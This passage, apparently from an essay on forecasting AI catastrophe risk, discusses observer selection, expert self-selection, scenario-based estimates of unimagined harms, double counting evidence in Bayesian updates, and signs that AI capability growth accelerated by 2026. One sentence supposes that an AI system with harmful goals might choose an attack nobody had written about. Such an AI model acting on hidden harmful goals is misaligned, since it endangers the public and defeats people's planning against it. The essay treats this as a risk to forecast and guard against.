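The last factor is the same for every value of P, so it can't favor any of them. The other factors give the formula for tossing a biased coin. Thomas compares survival to the silence of a dog that sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. Once we have counted the heads, we learn nothing more about the coin from the silence. *Anthropic Shadow* contains a formula of the same form for a series of disasters. With its uniform priors, the estimated chance of a disaster is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule.

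Thomas also explains why the original argument is tempting. If a researcher finds ten 100-year-olds who follow a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack is hardly evidence for the diet, because the researcher selected people who had reached 100. It would be good evidence if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100. According to Thomas, humanity's long survival is real evidence too.

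Eruptions affect how many people ever live, and some philosophers think that learning which person you are should make you favor hypotheses with fewer people. That would raise the estimated risk. Thomas rejects this reasoning but acknowledges that this step in the argument is disputed.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival so far to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they consider a rate that high almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10 percent, so the true rate is probably lower. Using the 2 million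 years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000.

They then tested whether observer selection could undermine these limits. Perhaps humans needed a long time to develop language and science, so anyone able to study the question would find a long history behind them. In a model where this development was equally likely to happen at any time, the limits rose by less than a factor of two, however slow the development was. This is because, if extinction were very common, the few people who became scientists would have done so unusually early and would see a short history.

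The limits fail only if scientific observers almost never appear early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because some communities in Africa had art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. The limits are also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and with the survival of *Homo erectus* for more than 1.7 million years. Thomas argues that the limits needed no correction at all, because even if science required 200,000 years of development, surviving those years would still be evidence of a low extinction rate.

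None of this puts an upper limit on the risk from AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that the record can't rule out high risks from dangers our ancestors didn't face. Humans lived those 200,000 years without advanced AI, so the years don't count as trials of it.

Observer selection hardly matters for AI disasters that people would survive. If a disaster has a 50 percent chance of happening and a 99 percent chance of leaving observers, the factor of 5.5 shrinks to 1.005. *Extinction of the human species* notes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, so nearly all disasters would leave observers. An AI accident that killed a million people would leave more than 8 billion others to record it, so the lack of such accidents is ordinary evidence.

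The dispute does affect forecasts of extinction itself. In the estimate for past inventions, Freitas-Groff counts each invention as a trial that did not cause extinction. A forecaster who agrees with Thomas can use that record without adjustment, but one who agrees with Ćirković and colleagues should give it little or no weight.

### Who studies AI risk, and which arguments they develop

Forecasters also learn from experts on AI risk, who are a self-selected sample of the people who have heard the arguments. People who find the case for catastrophe convincing are more likely to spend years working on it than people who don't.

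Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument with five steps. At each step, 60 percent of those still listening are persuaded and the rest leave. About 78 people stay to the end, and all of them believe the conclusion. A survey of those who stayed would find complete agreement, although about 922 people rejected one of the steps. Each person who left is also easy to dismiss individually, because most of those listening accepted the step that person rejected.

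This process would produce agreement whether or not the conclusion was true, so the agreement is weak evidence. It also affects which arguments exist, because people who accept the conclusion work out detailed replies to objections, while people who reject it usually move on to other subjects. The case for catastrophe can therefore look stronger than it would if both sides had worked equally hard. It could still be correct. Biologists are right about evolution, even though they have put far more work into the case for it than critics have put into the case against it.

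Skeptics are also a selected group. People who expect AI to be catastrophic may refuse to work at AI companies, so a survey of those companies' employees would miss them. Superforecasters built their records largely on questions that closed within months, where expecting little change is often right, and this habit could mislead them about the coming decades. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attributes the field's long history of bold predictions to vague concepts, the worldviews of those involved and the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI. These influences could distort optimistic forecasts as well as pessimistic ones.

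A forecaster should therefore ask how the members of a group became experts, and give less weight to the number who hold an opinion if holding it helped them become experts. The best check would be to recruit people before they have a view, pay them to study both sides in full, and report what all of them conclude, including those who lose interest. The adversarial collaboration by Rosenberg and colleagues did part of this, and the skeptics' median forecast barely moved. This suggests that long exposure to the arguments doesn't persuade everyone, but the organizers had chosen these participants for their skepticism, so it doesn't show what a random group would conclude.

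A forecaster can still judge experts' arguments on their merits, even if the experts are a selected group. If one side's case is less developed, the forecaster can ask a capable person to build the strongest version of it before comparing the two cases.

### Harms that nobody has imagined

Even a complete record contains only events that have happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. It warns against what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that the worst past event is the worst that can happen.

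Analysts who rely on the record will leave out most of the disasters that people have only imagined. If λ is the yearly frequency of such a disaster, ξ is its average cost, and π is the share of this risk that the analyst takes into account anyway, the missing cost per year is

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For example, a disaster that happens once every 50 years on average and costs $100 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion a year. An analyst who counts only a quarter of this risk misses $1.5 billion a year.

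Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy modeled on terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the weight of the explosive and the wind direction. Nothing like it had ever happened, but the details gave insurers a definite event for which to estimate losses.

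For AI, one group would write a similarly detailed scenario, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, would estimate its probability and cost. The organizers would combine these figures with estimates for disasters that have already happened, publish the result and start on another scenario.

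The underwriters who judge a frightening scenario's probability should be independent of the people who wrote it, because someone who has spent weeks making a story plausible may come to think it likely. Underwriters who had no part in the writing are freer to decide that the probability is close to zero. But separation helps only if they are more skeptical than the writers. If both groups are too anxious, the underwriters' estimates will still exaggerate the risk.

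The mathematics doesn't show that the underwriters' numbers would be accurate. Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against their own combined estimate, and when they allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss figures, they assume the mistakes average out to zero. They acknowledge that the estimates can't be checked against reality until a catastrophe occurs. Scenario writers may also favor events that are dramatic or resemble what they already know. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, because if every scenario were published, an AI system with harmful goals might choose an attack that nobody had written about.

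A forecaster shouldn't treat the sum of the scenarios' probabilities as the whole risk, because some harms will remain unimagined however many scenarios people write. The sum can also be too high if scenarios overlap. If one scenario is an AI-assisted attack on the power grid and another is a national blackout caused by AI, a single attack could fit both, and adding the two probabilities would count it twice.

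## Keeping the same evidence out of both the prior and the update

A forecaster can use evidence about a case either to help choose the reference class, and so set the prior, or to update that prior afterward. Both methods give the same answer, provided the forecaster uses each piece of evidence in only one of them.

In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 AI system releases lead to a serious incident, a rate of 2 percent. A warning sign, such as a failed safety test, comes before 10 of those 20 releases (50 percent) and 98 of the other 980 (10 percent). A developer is about to release a system that has shown this warning sign.

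A forecaster who starts from the broad class of all releases has odds of 20 to 980 for an incident. The warning is five times as common before an incident as otherwise, so the odds become 100 to 980, a probability of 9.3 percent. A forecaster who starts from the narrow class of releases with the warning finds that 10 of the 108 led to an incident, which is also 9.3 percent. The forecasts agree because both are based on the same 10 releases with an incident and the same 98 without one.

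Now suppose someone starts from the narrow class and multiplies the odds by five because the warning is five times as common before an incident. The forecast rises to 34 percent. If that were right, about 37 of the 108 releases with the warning would have led to an incident, but only 10 did.

| Route | Starting odds | Likelihood ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases, then update on the warning | 20 to 980 | 5 | 9.3% |
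| Releases with the warning, no update | 10 to 98 | 1 | 9.3% |
| Releases with the warning, then update on the warning | 10 to 98 | 5 | 34% |

The mistake is hard to spot because both numbers are correct. The narrow class has a rate of 9.3 percent, and the ratio is five among releases in general. Counting reassuring evidence twice is also a mistake, and it makes the estimate too low. A release without the warning has a 1.1 percent chance of an incident, but counting the missing warning twice would lower the estimate to 0.6 percent.

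### The rule and where it comes from

The rule comes from the fuller notation for Bayes' rule, with K as the class, H as the incident and E as the new evidence. Within the class, the share of releases that lead to an incident and also show the evidence is P(H | K) × P(E | H, K). The share that show the evidence without an incident is P(not H | K) × P(E | not H, K). Dividing one by the other gives the posterior odds:

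posterior odds = [P(H | K) / P(not H | K)] × [P(E | H, K) / P(E | not H, K)]

Every term covers only cases inside K, so each likelihood must be conditional on everything that defined the class. If every release in the class had the warning, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the textbook team when every team in the class had lost its leader. Once a forecaster uses a fact to adjust the rate, that fact also becomes part of K.

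Partial overlap is harder to notice than repetition. Suppose complaints from employees also come before 50 percent of incidents and 10 percent of other releases, but employees often complain about the same failed tests. Among the 108 releases with the warning, complaints came before 8 of the 10 that led to an incident and 49 of the 98 that didn't. The ratio within this class is 80 percent to 50 percent, or 1.6. The correct forecast for a release with both the warning and complaints is 8 in 57, or 14 percent. A forecaster who used the general ratio of five would again arrive at 34 percent.

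### Medical tests

Doctors face this problem whenever they combine a patient's symptoms with a test result. In *The information mismatch, and how to fix it*, Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025) describe a patient with a swollen calf. The doctor works out a Wells score, which uses factors such as swelling and a history of cancer to estimate the probability of a clot in a deep vein. The doctor then orders an ultrasound scan and looks up its published sensitivity (the share of people with a clot who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without one who test negative).

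The Wells score depends on this patient's symptoms, but the scan's published sensitivity and specificity don't. Bayes' rule requires the figures for patients with the same symptoms. Weisenthal and Chowdhry call this an information mismatch. The mismatch is harmless if symptoms make no difference to the scan result, both among people who have a clot and among people who don't, but they think this is rarely true. Severe clots are usually easier to detect, and the Wells score already reflects severity through leg tenderness and the extent of swelling.

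Suppose a patient's score gives a 50 percent chance of a clot, and the scan's published sensitivity is 90 percent and its specificity 95 percent. After a negative scan, the doctor calculates a 9.5 percent chance of a clot. But if the scan detects 95 percent of clots in patients with symptoms this severe, the correct figure is 5 percent. The published sensitivity understates how much a negative scan should lower the estimate. Using a likelihood from the wrong population can cause errors in either direction, and double counting is one such error, in which the reference class and the update share information.

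Weisenthal and Chowdhry discuss two kinds of study that would fix the mismatch. Researchers could report a test's accuracy separately for patients with different symptoms, or they could skip sensitivity and specificity and build a second risk score that includes the scan result. The second approach is like counting incidents directly in the narrow class. Both require records of many patients. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so a forecaster has to judge how strong the evidence is within the chosen class.

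Forecasters should ask whether the fact would be more common among members of the class that turned out badly than among the other members, even if they never write down a likelihood ratio. Weisenthal and Chowdhry point out that a doctor who combines the score and the scan informally has the same mismatch, although the lack of a precise number may make overconfidence less likely.

### How double counting enters AI forecasts

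It is easy to double count evidence when using the class of newly capable species. Freitas-Groff takes the class seriously partly because most arguments about AI risk concern intelligence in general, and also encourages readers to update the resulting priors on intuitive arguments by considering the odds ratio each implies. This is reasonable advice, but the first argument that comes to mind is often the one used to justify the class. If a reader starts from the species average of 6.7 percent and multiplies the odds by five because AI would be more capable than people, the forecast rises to 26 percent. But species are in the class because of their superior capability, so the ratio should be close to 1.

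A forecaster can still update on features that the reference class lacks, such as human design. Freitas-Groff suggests another, the potential for self-improvement, which might make an AI system more dangerous than the species rate implies.

It is less obvious that AI's speed can be counted twice. A reader who sees only the 6.7 percent might raise it because AI thinks faster than people, without knowing that Freitas-Groff's fifty-year estimates already allow for this. To avoid double counting, a forecaster needs to know the method used to calculate a rate as well as the cases that went into it.

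The reference class already reflects part of some arguments. One concern about machine learning is that rewarding behavior that scores well may give a system goals its developers never intended. Freitas-Groff notes that evolution also selects for intelligence indirectly, so the record of intelligent animals may already reflect some of this danger. If it does, only the remainder belongs in the update.

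Forecasters can make the same mistake with a class of dangerous technologies. In the earlier example, ten of the 40 technologies that scientists had warned about went on to cause serious harm. If a forecaster puts AI in this class, scientists' warnings about AI can't justify raising the 25 percent base rate, because scientists warned about all 40. The strength of the warnings could still matter. If most experts in the field had joined the warning for 60 percent of the harmful technologies (six of ten) and 20 percent of the harmless ones (six of 30), learning that most AI experts shared the concern would raise the forecast from 25 to 50 percent.

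A forecaster can also double count by revising the prior after seeing the posterior, as the AGI forecaster did by lowering a first-trial probability of 1 in 20. Suppose the forecaster who started from all releases gets a posterior of 9.3 percent and finds it too low for a system that has failed a safety test. Raising the prior from 2 to 8 percent raises the posterior to 30 percent, which seems more plausible. But 9.3 percent seemed too low because of the failed test, so the test now affects both the prior and the update.

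Revising a prior is fine if the surprising answer leads the forecaster to discover an independent error, such as a year of missing records. The forecaster can check by asking whether the same revision would have seemed necessary if the system had passed its test. The forecaster in this example would then have had no reason to quadruple the prior.

### Whether being early in history belongs in the prior

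The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord disagreed about whether one piece of evidence belongs in the prior or the update. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill asks whether someone who wants to improve the distant future could do more with the same resources now than at any other time. One reason to think so is the view that superintelligent AI will arrive soon and that its goals, or those of whoever controls it, will determine everything afterward.

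MacAskill began by treating all centuries alike. If we expect a million centuries to come, the prior for this one being the most influential is 1 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 if only the first tenth are candidates. He then counted our living early in history as one of several reasons to raise the estimate. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would take a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. MacAskill suggested that people in perhaps 1 percent of less influential centuries would also see apparently strong evidence that theirs was the most influential. That limits the ratio to about 100 and the posterior to about 1 in 1,000.

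Ord replied in the comments that the prior itself should be higher for earlier times. Human extinction and a permanent lock-in of one set of values can each happen only once, so an early event of this kind rules out later ones. Ord applied Laplace's rule of succession and measured history in people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which gives a prior of about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent with the Jeffreys prior. Fairly modest evidence could then push the probability above 10 percent.

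Treating earliness as an update rather than building it into the prior doesn't change the result. Starting at 1 in 100,000 and giving earliness a likelihood ratio of about 5,300 produces the same 5 percent. MacAskill conceded in the comments that someone could describe such arguments as setting the prior. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued more firmly that reasons to expect early people to be influential "shouldn't be built into one's fundamental prior", and called Ord's proposal a red herring.

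MacAskill and Ord mainly disagree about how much being early in history should count. MacAskill objected that Ord's result depends on when we start counting history, and that the same rule would give the first human a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that person knew billions would follow. Ord replied that the rule is for events that prevent later ones, and one person's strength doesn't prevent a later person from being stronger. This answers MacAskill's example well, but the start date remains a problem. Counting people reduces it, because populations were tiny for most of prehistory. Ord also objected that, before anyone has looked at the actual dangers, MacAskill's approach already implies that extinction in the next century is almost impossible.

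Someone who combines Ord's prior with MacAskill's evidence could easily count earliness twice. MacAskill's evidence includes humanity living on a single planet, which makes civilization smaller, more fragile and easier to influence. These are largely the reasons early times might matter more. Starting from Ord's 5 percent and multiplying the odds by five for this fact would give 21 percent, but much of the increase would come from counting earliness again. Unusually fast economic growth, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument, overlaps less with earliness. Growth was slow for most of early history, so its present speed distinguishes our time from other early times.

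### Using the same data to fit a theory and to test it

A forecaster might conclude from these examples that the same data should never be used for two purposes. Many climate scientists hold a similar rule. Their models contain uncertain quantities, such as how strongly aerosols (tiny particles in the air) cool the planet, and they often choose the values that best fit past temperatures. They then say the temperature record can't also support the model, because they used it to build the model.

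Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that this ban is too broad. A theory with an unknown quantity is a family of specific versions, one for each possible value. The probability of the data under the theory is an average over those versions, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

P(E | T) = Σ P(E | version) × P(version | T)

Suppose that under one theory the incident rate is either 1 or 3 percent per release, and under another it is either 10 or 30 percent. Within each theory, the two rates start out equally likely. Twenty releases then pass without an incident. Under the first theory, the probability of this is 82 percent if the rate is 1 percent and 54 percent if it is 3 percent, for an average of 68 percent. Under the second, it is 12 percent if the rate is 10 percent and less than 0.1 percent if it is 30 percent, for an average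 of 6 percent.

The 20 releases favor the lower rate within each theory, and they also favor the low-rate theory over its rival by about 11 to 1. Both effects come from a single application of Bayes' rule, so there is no double counting. The forecaster would double count if they took the updated weights within each theory and then used the same 20 releases to compare the theories again. That would raise the odds to about 65 to 1, as if there had been 40 releases.

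Climate researchers have used data in this legitimate way. Steele and Werndl discuss a study by Harvey and Kaufmann that compared climate models containing only human influences with models that also included natural ones. Harvey and Kaufmann used the same temperature records to estimate the strength of the aerosol effect and to compare the two groups of models. All the best-fitting versions included natural influences, and their aerosol effects fell in the weaker half of the range the researchers had started with.

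The ban does hold in some special cases. In *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl (2016) compare two formulas, each with three unknown numbers and no random error. Three data points fix all the numbers in both formulas. Because both then fit perfectly, and every version was equally plausible at the start, those points don't favor either formula. Only a fourth point, which fits one formula and contradicts the other, distinguishes between them. Forecasts about AI are rarely this tidy, because they involve probabilities and a single result seldom rules out a hypothesis.

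The exchange between MacAskill and Ord shows why a forecaster may need the same data for both the prior and the update. Ord suggested that someone unsure which prior to use could mix them, and that the final probability would stay substantial if his own prior got a reasonable share of the weight. A commenter replied that a long history without such an event should also count against priors like Ord's, which made an early event likely. Ord agreed that this would weaken the argument.

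In a rough calculation, history so far amounts to about 20 periods like the present one, measured by the number of people who have lived. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 20 periods passing without the event is 1 in 21. If Ord's prior and a rival that expected no event this early begin with equal weight, this event-free record should reduce Ord's share to 1 in 22. The mixture then gives about 0.2 percent for the present period. Keeping Ord's share at one half would give 2.5 percent, because we would be using the record to update Ord's prior but not its weight against the rival.

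### Evidence that has already shaped the prior

Data can't support a hypothesis again if they already influenced its prior probability. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who finds an expensive earring and strands of hair at a murder scene and announces that a rich visitor is the most plausible killer. The detective has already taken the earring and hair into account, so those items can't count as further evidence against the visitor. Treating them as new evidence would apply the same likelihood ratio twice. In the release example, this would turn a ratio of 5 into 25 and raise the forecast from 9.3 percent to 34 percent.

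The detective can still ask how strong the earring and hair are as evidence. That requires a counterfactual prior, the probability the detective would have given to the visitor's guilt without knowing about either clue. Steele and Werndl acknowledge that such a prior is difficult to construct and that philosophers disagree about what it means. For AI, a forecaster could set the prior using only what people knew at some earlier date, then update on everything learned since. The forecaster could also use today's estimate as the prior and update only on later evidence, which avoids having to imagine not knowing something.

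Old evidence can also determine which hypotheses people consider. The detective doesn't list people who would have been suspects if the clues had been different. Climate scientists likewise tend to work with models that have some chance of fitting the record. If a forecaster divided all the prior probability among the hypotheses selected this way and then updated on the same evidence, those hypotheses would look too plausible as a group. Steele and Werndl say their counterfactual priors should presumably add up to less than 1, which leaves some probability for the rejected alternatives.

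People who write AI scenarios today build them around what they know of current systems, so a scenario's match with what those systems do is weak evidence for it. A scenario written before those systems existed deserves more credit for the same match, although someone who looks through enough old scenarios will find a few that were right by luck.

### When the case belongs to its own class

Freitas-Groff included current AI systems among the reference classes for superhuman AI. Anyone who bases a prior on that class and then updates on the same systems' incidents counts those incidents twice. The problem is milder if the case supplying the evidence is only one of several members of the reference class.

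Suppose ten developers have each made 100 releases. The developer being forecast had 8 incidents, and the other nine had 12 in total, so the class rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. A forecaster who gives equal weight to the class rate and the developer's own rate of 8 percent gets 5 percent. But the developer's 8 incidents are also among the 20, so they are counted twice. Without that developer, the class rate is 12 in 900, or 1.3 percent, and the forecast is 4.7 percent.

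Statisticians often accept this small error. Using empirical Bayes, they estimate the prior from a whole collection of cases and then update it on each case's own record. Each record therefore influences the prior it later updates. This influence is small with hundreds of cases but can be large with few. If there were only one other developer, with 1 incident in 100 releases, the class rate would be 4.5 percent and the forecast 6.3 percent. Leaving the developer being forecast out of its own class would lower the forecast to 4.5 percent.

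Leave-one-out estimation removes the overlap by calculating the prior for each case from all the others. This follows from the rule for likelihoods, with the other cases' records as K:

P(rate of this case | all records) ∝ P(rate of this case | other records) × P(this case's record | its rate)

Each record now appears once. The formula assumes that if we knew this developer's true rate, the other developers' records wouldn't help us predict its incidents. It also requires a range of possible rates, because 12 incidents at nine developers don't determine the class rate exactly. Leaving a case out makes the most difference in small classes, such as the handful of companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

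### Evidence that enters nowhere

A forecaster who worries about double counting can make the opposite mistake and leave evidence out. They might start from the 2 percent rate for all releases and refuse to update on the warning because some of those releases had warnings too. However, a base rate fully reflects a fact only if every member of the class shares it, and only 108 in 1,000 releases had the warning. The rate was 9.3 percent for those releases and 1.1 percent for the other 892, which averages to 2 percent. A forecaster who ignores the warning therefore predicts 2 percent for this release instead of 9.3 percent.

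The exchange between MacAskill and Ord could also mislead a reader in this way. Someone who adopts MacAskill's uniform prior but agrees with Ord that we shouldn't update on earliness will leave earliness out of both the prior and the update.

Averaging several reference classes risks both counting a fact twice and leaving it out, because the fact may be built into one class and missing from another. For example, the even split between newly capable species and known extinction threats gave 3.3 percent. If a forecaster thinks superior intelligence should multiply the odds by ten for a threat that would otherwise resemble an asteroid, applying that factor to the average gives 26 percent. This counts intelligence twice for the species class, which already reflects it, but not applying the factor at all leaves intelligence out of the class of known threats.

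The forecaster should update each class separately before averaging. The species rate stays at 6.7 percent and the rate for known threats rises from 0.0054 to 0.054 percent, so the average barely changes. (This assumes that the argument doesn't also change how much weight each class deserves.)

A table listing each item of evidence, its original source and where the forecast uses it can help to catch both mistakes. For the species class, the table would put superior capability under the choice of class, speed under the calculation of the fifty-year rate, and human design under the update. An item used in two places needs checking for overlap, and an item not used anywhere needs either a place or a reason to leave it out.

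## Deciding whether the past rate still applies to AI

A forecaster who counts all the evidence only once can still get a bad estimate, because the process that produced the past cases may have changed. Forecasts of AI progress from 2022 show how large this error can be.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. Participants also forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035, but AI systems reached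 gold-medal level in July 2025.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved. Besides the Olympiad result, these were scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

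| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, although they were surprised too. Some people who don't rely on base rates also gave low estimates for the Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post about a wager on the same contest, reports an estimate of 16 percent from Yudkowsky, who had warned about advanced AI for years.

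Across all 38 questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. They had also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were right to expect more change than the superforecasters did in AI but not in climate technology, so the results don't support a general rule of trusting whichever group expects more change.

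The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters.

Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even it didn't clearly beat the extended trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Old rates are therefore usually a good guide, but a forecaster needs some way to recognize the exceptions.

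### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematical conjectures used to be solved at an unusually steady rate. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which had been settled. It used a Kaplan–Meier estimator because leaving out the unsolved conjectures would have made the waits look too short. For each length of time after which a conjecture was solved, this method calculates the share of conjectures open for that long that stayed open, then multiplies those shares together. An unsolved conjecture therefore counts for as long as it has been open.

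The resulting curve closely matched an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. That means a conjecture had the same chance of being solved in any year, however old it was:

1 − 2^(−1/117) = 0.6 percent

Davidson used this rate, 1 in 170 a year, as one of four guides to when AGI will arrive. Over two years, it gives a 1.2 percent chance. Bergal warns that the rate could be too high, because people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that someone solved, or too low, because very hard problems may be more famous.

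In 2024, the curve fitted centuries of data, but a forecaster had reason to doubt it because nearly all the solutions had come from people working without AI. The curve therefore described how fast people solve problems. A forecaster who wrote this down would have seen that a capable new kind of solver could make the rate obsolete. In July 2024, an AI system reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad.

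That was good evidence that AI could write difficult proofs, but weak evidence that it could resolve famous open problems. Olympiad problems have known solutions, which talented teenagers can find within hours. A reasonable forecaster might have given a 20 percent chance that AI would raise the yearly rate from 0.6 percent to 10 percent by 2026. The forecast for any one conjecture would then have been about 2.5 percent a year, four times the old rate but still low. The forecaster couldn't have known which problems would be resolved, but wouldn't have been confident that the old rate still applied.

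The old rate failed in 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes this as the first time AI had settled a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics. More famous results followed in the fall. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying tables of numbers grows with the size of the tables. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, settled a question open since 1859.

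We can test the old rate by asking how often it would produce three such results in two months. Suppose 100 equally famous problems were open at the start of October. At the old rate, mathematicians would settle an average of about 0.1 of them in two months, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 7,000. This overstates the surprise, because we chose those two months after seeing the results, but the chance is still below 1 in 500 if we allow for a dozen such periods since late 2024. The number of open problems matters more. With 1,000 of them, the old rate would produce three or more results about 8 percent of the time, which isn't very surprising. There probably aren't 1,000 open problems as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, so the rate has almost certainly changed.

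The new rate is much harder to estimate. In April, the mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that models were having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Suppose AI systems have solved three famous problems. Their success rate is 15 percent if they seriously attempted 20, but 0.3 percent if they attempted 1,000. Forecasters need the number of attempts to estimate whether AI will solve a particular problem, but not to estimate whether it will solve another famous problem next year, because AI has solved three in either case.

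The remaining problems may also be harder. Tao described models as very good at searching long lists for easy problems, and success rates should fall as those run out. In earlier years, some apparent solutions were forgotten proofs that the AI had found in obscure publications. Those show skill at searching but shouldn't count as new solutions.

One remedy is to fix the list of problems before the attempts begin. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, eleven mathematicians did this in the First Proof project. They chose ten problems from work they had finished but not published, and gave AI systems about a week to solve them. Every failure is counted, and no system can look up the answers. The problems are steps in ordinary research, though, so a good score wouldn't give a success rate for famous conjectures.

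### Distinguishing a new trend from noise

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses a stricter test than looking for a bend in a graph, since people who look for a bend can easily find one. Epoch AI took four measures of AI ability and fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data only, measured how badly the curve predicted the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. A flexible curve therefore doesn't score better for fitting random noise. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping a single AI model would change which curve predicted best.

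Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, built from unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models to do better. Epoch AI cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

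The evidence from inside AI companies is more dramatic, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence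 had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models also sped up about twofold, but not until late 2025. Each company had one acceleration, so Anthropic's may have come from the same change in training methods, made later. A better training method could raise the pace once and leave it there, whereas AI that speeds up AI research should keep raising the pace as it improves.

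The public record alone doesn't settle whether the past rate still applies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's released models could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but argues that the company's unreleased models rule that out. The unreleased models are evidence against a return to the old pace, but they are still consistent with a one-time doubling of the pace.

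The growth rate of a total can also change while the growth rate of each part stays the same. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year all along, and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic came to make up a larger share of the total. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold to 6.7-fold. Similarly, the overall rate of AI incidents could rise if people moved from safer systems to riskier ones, even if the rate for each system stayed the same.

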